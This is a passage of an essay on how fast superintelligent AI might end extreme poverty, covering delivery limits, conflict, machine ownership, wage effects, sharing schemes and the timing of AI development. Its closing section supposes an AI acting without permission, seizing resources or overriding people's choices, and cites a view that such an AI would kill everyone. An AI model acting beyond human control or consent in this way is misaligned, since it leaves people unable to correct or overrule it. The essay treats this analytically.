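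Covid-19 vaccines were a global test of physical delivery. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Eleven weeks later, COVAX, the international programme for supplying poorer countries, made its first delivery, of 600,000 doses to Ghana. By the end of 2021, health workers around the world had given about 9 billion doses, more than one for every person alive. Yet fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any, and a year later about a quarter had. The World Health Organization had aimed to vaccinate 70% of every country's population by the middle of 2022.

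A shortage of vaccines was the main problem in the first year. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses, and India, which made many of the doses for COVAX, restricted exports in March 2021 when its own cases surged. By 2022 manufacturers were making enough, but poor countries still lacked refrigerators, health workers and transport. Many people also did not want the vaccine, especially where Covid-19 seemed less dangerous than malaria or hunger. Even in 2021, when doses were scarce, the Democratic Republic of Congo gave back about 1.3 million of its first 1.7 million because it could not use them before they expired.

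Vaccines are a hard test of delivery because they have to stay cold and a trained person has to inject them, although a dose weighs almost nothing and most people need only a few. A country with enough staff and vaccine can work very fast. India gave more than 20 million doses in one day in September 2021. At that rate, everyone in the low-income countries could have had one dose in about five weeks.

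### Building water, power, clinics and schools

Some parts of poverty take longer to end because a household cannot buy what it lacks on its own. In countries the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict, only 71% of people have basic drinking water and 47% have basic sanitation, according to the bank's figures from October 2026, reported in Sözcü's *Ekonomik kriz her gün derinleşiyor*.

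The UN's index of such deprivations shows roughly how fast they usually fall. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* reports that 33 countries, six of them in sub-Saharan Africa, have halved their rate in the past 15 years. A country that started at 40% and halved its rate every 15 years would take about 80 years to reach 1%. But money and skilled workers were scarce over the past 15 years, so cheap robots and materials could make progress much faster. With prefabricated parts, a village could have a well and solar panels within weeks. A city's sewers would take years, because builders would have to dig up streets and the city would have to settle who owns the land.

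Services also depend on people. A nurse typically trains for about three years and a doctor for six or more. An AI that could diagnose patients by phone would help long before enough doctors had trained, but people would still have to deliver babies and set broken bones until robots could. Schooling takes even longer. In fragile and conflict-affected economies, 90% of school-age children do not reach minimum reading standards, according to the World Bank's *Extreme Poverty is Rising Fast in Economies Hit by Conflict, Instability* (2025). Excellent AI tutors might teach a child to read in a few months, but a full primary education would probably still take much longer.

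Some of the damage is also hard to undo. Sözcü reports that about one in three young children in these economies is stunted, meaning much too short for their age because of poor nutrition or repeated illness. Feeding a stunted ten-year-old well will help, but it won't fully make up for what the child missed as a baby.

### Conflict and consent

About half of the extremely poor live in places where delivery is hardest. In 2025 the World Bank counted 421 million of them in 39 economies affected by conflict or instability, 21 of which were in active conflict. It expects the number to reach 435 million by 2030, nearly 60% of the world's extremely poor.

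The poverty rate in these economies is close to 40%, compared with 6% in other developing economies. Their GDP per person has shrunk by 1.8% a year since 2020. Half of them have been in this state for at least 15 years, so peace could take a very long time to come. Mahler names seven countries that combine conflict with poor economic management and high corruption: Afghanistan, Haiti, Mozambique, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen.

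Delivering aid in a war requires the consent of whoever controls the territory. A government may block food from reaching a rebel-held area to starve the rebels. An armed group may let trucks through only if it can tax them or take some of the cargo. Phone payments don't depend on roads, but a government can still block them by shutting down banks and phone networks. Most people in Ethiopia's Tigray region had neither banking nor phone service for more than a year during the war of 2020–22.

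The polio vaccine is cheap and health workers give it as drops, yet wild polio still spreads in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where militants have banned vaccination campaigns and killed vaccinators.

Some aid can still get through during a conflict. Most adults in Somalia use mobile money, and aid agencies there have sent cash through it for years. Drones could also drop food in places that trucks can't reach, but an army could shoot them down, and armed men could take the food that landed. A superintelligence with enough weapons could overpower these forces, but that would be a military conquest and might kill the people it was meant to help.

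### Amodei's forecast for poor countries

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses what could happen in poor countries in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre. In his "dream scenario", their economies grow by 20% a year. Half of this growth comes from better economic decisions, made with help from "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from new technology spreading on its own, as mobile phones did in Africa. He writes that sub-Saharan Africa would then reach China's present GDP per person in five to ten years.

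That timing is slightly too optimistic even if the growth happens. Amodei puts GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, and China's is around $13,000, or 6.5 times as much. At 20% a year, total output takes a little over ten years to grow that much. But the population of high-poverty countries grows by almost 2.5% a year, so output per person would rise by only about 17% a year. It would reach about $4,400 after five years and $13,000 after about 12.

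Extreme poverty could end sooner. If every household's income rose by 17% a year, someone living on $1.50 a day would pass $3.00 in about four and a half years. Going from $3.00 to $28 would take another 14 years.

Amodei cites East Asian economies as a precedent. Several of them grew by about 10% a year for decades, and he credits their governments with choosing a few key policies, such as promoting exports. China's growth reached around 15% in its best years. No large country has sustained 20% growth for a decade.

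A few small countries have grown faster after finding oil. Guyana's economic growth averaged about 40% a year from 2020 to 2024, which made its economy more than five times as large. Equatorial Guinea grew even faster in some years of the 1990s. In both cases, foreign companies brought the equipment and expertise, much as a superintelligence might. But in 2006, when Equatorial Guinea's GDP per person was among the highest in Africa, about three-quarters of its people were still below the national poverty line. These cases show that a small country can grow by 20% a year, and that such growth can leave most of its people poor.

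Growth has missed many people worldwide too. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that global consumption has risen by 70% since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because anyone whose consumption rose enough no longer counts as extremely poor. But it fits the fact that the remaining poor increasingly live in countries whose economies aren't growing.

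Amodei is less sure of this part of his essay than of his predictions about science. He worries that corruption and poverty make each other worse, that governments may not want economic advice from an AI, and that some people will refuse new technology. He is most optimistic about health, where he expects about half of the benefits of AI to reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He also rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in "seconds or days".

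Lockwood, in notes on the essay, objects that economies depend on human behaviour, which would be as unpredictable to an AI as it is to people. This is too pessimistic about economic policy. The planners in South Korea and Taiwan could not predict what each citizen would do, but some of their decisions were still much better than others. The objection is stronger against a detailed plan that depends on millions of people reacting as expected.

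### What planning and persuasion could shorten

A superintelligence could cut many of these delays without new machines by planning shipping routes, finding spare refrigerators, and predicting which clinics will run out of medicine. A commenter in *the costs of caution*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to imagine 100 million highly competent people working remotely on every step of making and distributing Covid-19 vaccines. Such a workforce would surely have helped, for example by sending doses only to places that could use them in time, but it would not have made India resume exports or rich countries give up their place in the queue.

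Help with registration might let Novissi reach many more poor people. Suppose an AI phoned people in their own language and helped them register, so that 75% of the poorest voters tried and 95% of those succeeded. With the same algorithm and phone records, the programme would reach about a quarter of the poorest voters, up from about a tenth. If it also dropped the poverty test and paid everyone who registered, it would reach about 70% but cost much more. The remaining 30% would include many people without phones.

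An AI could also speed up some decisions through persuasion. If it was patient, knew the local language and answered every question, it might convince a family to accept a vaccine, or show a finance minister how a reform would pay for itself. Amodei notes that most people eventually adopt new technology when they can choose for themselves, while collective political decisions have held back technologies such as nuclear power. So refusals by individuals would probably delay delivery less than refusals by governments.

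Some people, however, refuse because cooperating would harm their interests. A general who profits from a war, or an official who lives on bribes, has no mistaken belief for an AI to correct. The AI could offer them money or safety in exchange for cooperating, and this might work quite often, since the sums would be small for a very rich economy. But paying people to stop obstructing aid also gives others a reason to start obstructing it. In a war, each side may have its own AI adviser, which is partly why Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace.

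## Who would own the machines and whether the output would be shared

The world could cut extreme poverty to about 1% for roughly half a percent of its yearly output, but nobody pays for it. If machines multiplied output a hundredfold, the same sum would be about 0.005% of output, but that wouldn't guarantee that anybody would pay it.

The history of foreign aid only partly supports this. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. In 2024 they gave 0.33% on average, down from about 0.5% in 1960, although their income per person had more than tripled since then. Total aid still grew, because a smaller share of a much larger income was more money.

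### The generosity argument

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) argues that if the world became very rich, sharing even a small part of the wealth would help people a great deal. In its example, 5% of world output would be enough to give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. For that, output would have to rise 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings.

They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether that state gave 0.1% or nothing would decide whether billions of people stayed poor, while the same choice by a poor state matters little. They conclude that preventing generosity from falling to zero would matter more than raising its average.

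The table shows the cost of three goals as a share of world output, if population and prices stay the same. The last two columns assume that everyone, including the rich, gets the full payment.

| World output | Extreme poverty cut to about 1% | $28 a day for everyone | $40,000 a year for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 77% | 300% |
| 10 times today's | 0.05% | 8% | 30% |
| 100 times today's | 0.005% | 0.8% | 3% |
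| 1,000 times today's | 0.0005% | 0.08% | 0.3% |

Fewer people would also have to agree to the spending. Today, raising $500 billion a year would take several governments. The Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year, so in an economy a hundred times larger, a foundation of the same relative size would spend $900 billion a year and could cover the whole cost without any parliament's approval.

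The argument has four premises:

- Output rises many times over.
- The things poor people need do not become much more expensive.
- Someone who controls at least a small part of the output wants to help.
- Cost is the only serious obstacle.

The last premise fails in many of the places where extreme poverty is worst. A government that blocks food to starve rebels would have the same reason to do so in a richer world. Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim to aims that few people oppose for reasons other than cost.

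### What the owners might want instead

Some people want more than any economy can give them. An owner of the machines might want to cover the land with solar panels and factories, or use all the energy the planet can safely release as heat. That would raise the price of farmland, and therefore of food.

If scarce land made food ten times as expensive, a poor family that spends half its money on food would need 5.5 times as much money to keep its old standard of living. A donor in an economy a hundred times larger could easily cover that, but a family without a donor could starve.

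A desire for status is less of a threat to sharing, because someone who wants to be the richest person alive can still be the richest when everyone else has $40,000 a year.

Generous owners might end up with a smaller share of wealth than selfish ones. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once nearly all income comes from machines, the people who start richest and save most will eventually own almost everything. Anyone who gives money away has less to reinvest, but a very small gift barely slows the growth of their wealth. If two equally rich owners each earn 30% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other gives away 0.1% of the income and reinvests the rest, the giver will still have about 98% as much as the other after a century.

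### When rulers no longer need the public

Poor people have some power today because rulers and employers need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and they can refuse. Robots could do all of this work. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support and keep more of the country's output for itself.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman expects democracies to share the output much more widely than dictatorships. Voters who could no longer earn much would have strong reasons to demand a share. High taxes would also do less harm, because they would no longer discourage people from working. Dictators would have fewer practical reasons to treat their people well, so how they treated them would depend largely on what the dictators wanted. Oil money already follows this pattern, with Norway and Alaska sharing theirs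 widely while small elites in some other countries steal most of it.

Shulman sees emigration as one protection, because a cruel government would lose little by letting people leave. But rich countries would have to let them in, and today they admit few of the world's poorest people.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They argue that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may stay widespread even when nobody needs human workers. This is not very reassuring for a farmer in a poor country, who can do little damage to a distant owner of robots.

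### How wages could fall before the gains arrive

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, because they needed people to run them. A worker with a tractor produces more than one with a hoe, so employers pay more for the worker's time. A robot that does the whole job lowers wages. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that wages would fall to about the price of the robot, which might be too little to live on.

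The most an employer would pay for an hour of such work is roughly

robot's price / hours it works before wearing out + cost of power per hour

Suppose a robot works 8,000 hours a year for three years and uses 0.3 kilowatts of power at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If it costs $31,000, about the average price of AgiBot's robots, the limit on wages is $1.32 an hour, or $10.60 for an eight-hour day. At the $5,000 that Shulman thinks possible, the limit is 24 cents an hour, or $1.90 a day. For a worker who supports a family of four, that is less than 50 cents per person a day, below the extreme poverty line even after allowing for low local prices. Repairs, interest and the cost of running the AI would raise these limits somewhat.

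Bangladesh could lose its main export industry years before anyone set up a way to share the new wealth. Clothing makes up more than 80% of its exports and employs about four million people. Their minimum wage is about $4 per working day, so a robot that could sew as well as they do would undercut them at $5,000 but not at $31,000.

Many of the extremely poor grow their own food and earn little in wages, so they would be safer from this at first. But cheap food from automated farms could lower the price of any crops they sell. Families that buy most of their food would benefit.

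The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects machines to keep complementing people. He thinks those who work well with machines will become very rich and will pay others for personal services. People can usually find something to sell even when machines are better at everything, as long as the machines are in use elsewhere, but they may not earn enough to live on. Most of the world's poorest people also live far from anyone rich enough to employ servants.

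Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's claim that nearly all income will go to the owners of machines. He argues that this requires either machines that can replace people perfectly at every task, or machines that keep earning enough to justify building more of them forever. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If investors want a 5% return, a $30,000 machine that loses a tenth of its value each year has to earn $4,500 in its first year, while one that loses half its value has to earn $16,500. Investors would build fewer short-lived machines, and workers would keep more of the income.

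Albrecht is probably right that workers' share of income won't fall to zero soon. But poverty depends more on how much workers earn than on their share. If the share fell from 60% to 6% while output rose a hundredfold, workers as a group would earn ten times as much as before. If it fell that far while output only doubled, they would lose four-fifths of their income. Poor workers are therefore most at risk early on, when robots are cheap enough to replace them but haven't yet made the world much richer.

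### Poor countries own few of the machines

Poor countries have usually caught up by combining cheap labour with foreign equipment and know-how, as South Korea and China did. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that this strategy would stop working once machines could easily replace workers. Companies would no longer need to build factories where labour is cheap. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

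If poor countries stopped catching up with rich ones, that would not by itself keep anyone in extreme poverty. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, roughly a fortieth of the American level. If capital grew at the same rate everywhere and both incomes rose a hundredfold, the region's income per person would still be a fortieth of America's, but it would be $200,000 a year.

How fast a superintelligence could end poverty depends on who owns the capital. Large investors can often get higher returns than small ones, so capital in poor countries might grow more slowly. Foreigners also own much of the capital there, including about half of South Africa's natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel. Someone with no savings, land or shares would get nothing directly from the growth. Even in the United States, about a quarter of people have no wealth and 42% own no stocks.

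Governments could use taxes to share the output with their own citizens. Shulman points out in his 80,000 Hours interview that they already redistribute a large share of output. If they kept doing so while output rose a hundredfold or more, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. But governments spend most tax revenue at home, and a poor country such as Malawi can't tax a robot factory in Texas.

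He also suggests a way to share across borders. If the planet can safely release only so much heat, a treaty could give every country a quota based on its population, and poor countries could sell what they didn't use. Natural resources now bring in about 5% of world income. An equal share of that would be worth about $1.80 a day per person at today's output, and $180 a day if output rose a hundredfold and the 5% held steady. Countries with a lot of land and energy would lose from such a treaty, so they would have to agree before they knew how much.

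### Ways to share and when they would pay

Proposals for sharing the gains differ in how soon the money would arrive and in who would receive it.

| Proposal | When it could pay | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|
| Public investment fund | After the fund has grown, usually years | Citizens of the country that owns it |
| Windfall clause | After a company makes enormous profits | Whomever the clause names |
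| Tax on capital | Soon after a law passes, but a global tax needs a treaty | Mainly the taxing country |
| Tax on AI computing | Soon after a law passes | Countries with many data centres |
| Quotas for heat or resources | After a global treaty | Every country, by population |
| "Universal high income" | After machines produce enough | Depends on who pays |

Alaska created a public fund from its oil income in 1976 and paid the first dividends in 1982. To provide $500 billion a year, a fund that paid out 4% annually would need $12.5 trillion, about six times the size of Norway's oil fund. If its investments doubled every year, a $100 billion fund could reach that size in seven years. *Superintelligence 17* describes a variation that gives each citizen a portfolio of shares at age 18, possibly with a temporary ban on selling them. Neither plan helps foreigners unless the country chooses to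 include them.

Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose the clause took a fifth of annual profits above $1.1 trillion, which is about 1% of world output. No company has ever earned that much, and a company would have to earn about $3.6 trillion to owe $500 billion a year. The clause might therefore pay nothing during the early period when wages were falling. Its advantage is that companies can sign it now at little cost. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that agreeing to share the gains would work as insurance, because hardly anyone knows yet who will win and most people would prefer a certain share to a small chance of everything.

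Taxes could start sooner. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on AI computing, a 10% tax would raise at most $100 billion, a fifth of the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. Trammell and Patel prefer a steep global tax on capital, but they expect it to be hard to enforce because investors can put new money in countries with lower taxes. At a 5% return, a low-tax country would take most of a decade to have twice the capital of a high-tax country that started out equally rich. At a 100% return, it would take less than a year, so a successful tax haven might soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it.

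Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers as long as they still had jobs. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, then under a 50% tax nobody builds a machine unless it earns 10%. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. This is a good argument against a heavy tax early on, unless the revenue reaches the workers who lose. It gets weaker as machines take over more of the work.

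Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted a "universal high income", meaning that machines will make enough for everyone to live well. The prediction leaves out the hard part, which is who would pay that income to a family in South Sudan.

Countries and companies have made some promises that could move money across borders. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, which shows that tax treaties are possible. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation got a stake worth about $130 billion and promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks. Even if all of that went to the extremely poor, it would cover about 18 days of the yearly cost. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders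 had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These gifts are large, but they don't give poor people an enforceable claim to the money.

Shulman wants countries to obtain such claims before a superintelligence exists. He gives the example of the Netherlands, which could ask for a treaty guaranteeing it a share of the benefits because Dutch machines are essential for making advanced chips. Few poor countries have anything comparable to bargain with, so their stronger argument is a moral one. Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone on Earth would bear the risks of superintelligence, including people who have never heard of it, and that fairness requires that they also get some of the benefits.

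### Going slowly on purpose

Governments might limit nanofactories even if the machines worked well. A nanofactory that could make anything could make weapons, or more nanofactories that nobody controlled. Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder proposed in 2003 that household machines should make only approved products.

Limits like these need not cause a long delay. If inspectors took a week to check the machines after each of the 33 doublings needed to supply everyone, the build-up would take about eight months instead of 17 days. If they approved the design once and then checked only samples, the delay would be much shorter. A rule that kept nanofactories out of poor countries would cause a far longer delay, although licensed plants elsewhere could still export pipes and solar panels to them.

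Other people want to slow AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, while Amodei asked developers in September 2026 to slow down. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes a middle course in which the economy doubles every year instead of every month. Reaching the $28 standard takes about 2.3 doublings, so this slowdown would delay it by roughly two years. Shulman thinks the slowdown would require an agreement among the great powers, because each would fear the military strength of a rival that grew faster.

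Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, and around four million of them would have lived if every country had matched the child death rate of rich countries. But a year's delay would lead to such deaths only if AI would have prevented them that year. Governments could also prevent many of these deaths now with vaccines, clean water and cash, so the delay would not be their only cause.

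Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case against long delays. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, since 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

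(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If people lived only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would drop to 33%.

The model assumes that everyone shares in the benefits, which is in doubt for poor people. The table adds the chance that a given person gets the treatment if the launch succeeds, and assumes that people who miss out live 40 more years as before.

| Chance of sharing in the benefits | Highest risk at which a launch still adds to life expectancy |
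|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0% | No risk at all |

Bostrom argues that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than comfortable people should, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. That makes sense if they can expect a share of the benefits, but a launch brings only danger to someone with no prospect of a share. His paper does not address which countries would benefit.

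Bostrom's models that include timing usually favour waiting months or a few years. Waiting is worthwhile while safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe faster than people die of other causes. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting another year is worthwhile if it would lower the risk by more than about two percentage points. He thinks the best plan would often be to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers learn most from testing the real system.

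Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could move the work to secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. These risks are serious, but they are reasons to design a pause carefully. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he stressed that other important factors would also affect the best date.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he notes that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence.

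Organising a vote would take time, and some governments would not let their people vote freely. But a real vote would give poor people bargaining power. Most of humanity lives on less than $28 a day, so a majority would probably need many of their votes, and they could demand a guaranteed share of the output in return.

### An AI that obeys and an AI that decides for itself

If a superintelligence acts only on instructions, poverty ends only as fast as the people instructing it allow. It could plan a worldwide payment programme in an hour and then wait years for a treaty. A company or president with sole control could move much faster than a parliament, but could choose to do nothing for the poor, and nobody could overrule them. Shulman suggests building AI systems that answer to several authorities, such as a legislature and courts as well as a president. This would slow some decisions but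 make it harder for one person to keep everything the machines produce.

A superintelligence acting on its own could proceed without waiting for permission. If the law let it own property, it might earn half a percent of world output by selling its services and give the money away. It might instead seize what it needed. The generosity argument applies to such an AI as much as to a rich state, since even a slight concern for people could be enough to end their poverty. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI built with current methods would almost certainly lack that concern and would kill everyone.

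Even a kind AI of this sort would leave people without a say. If it decided that a village should move or a country should have a different government, nobody could make it reconsider. It would still have to wait for ships, wells and schools, so acting without consent would save only the time people spend deciding.
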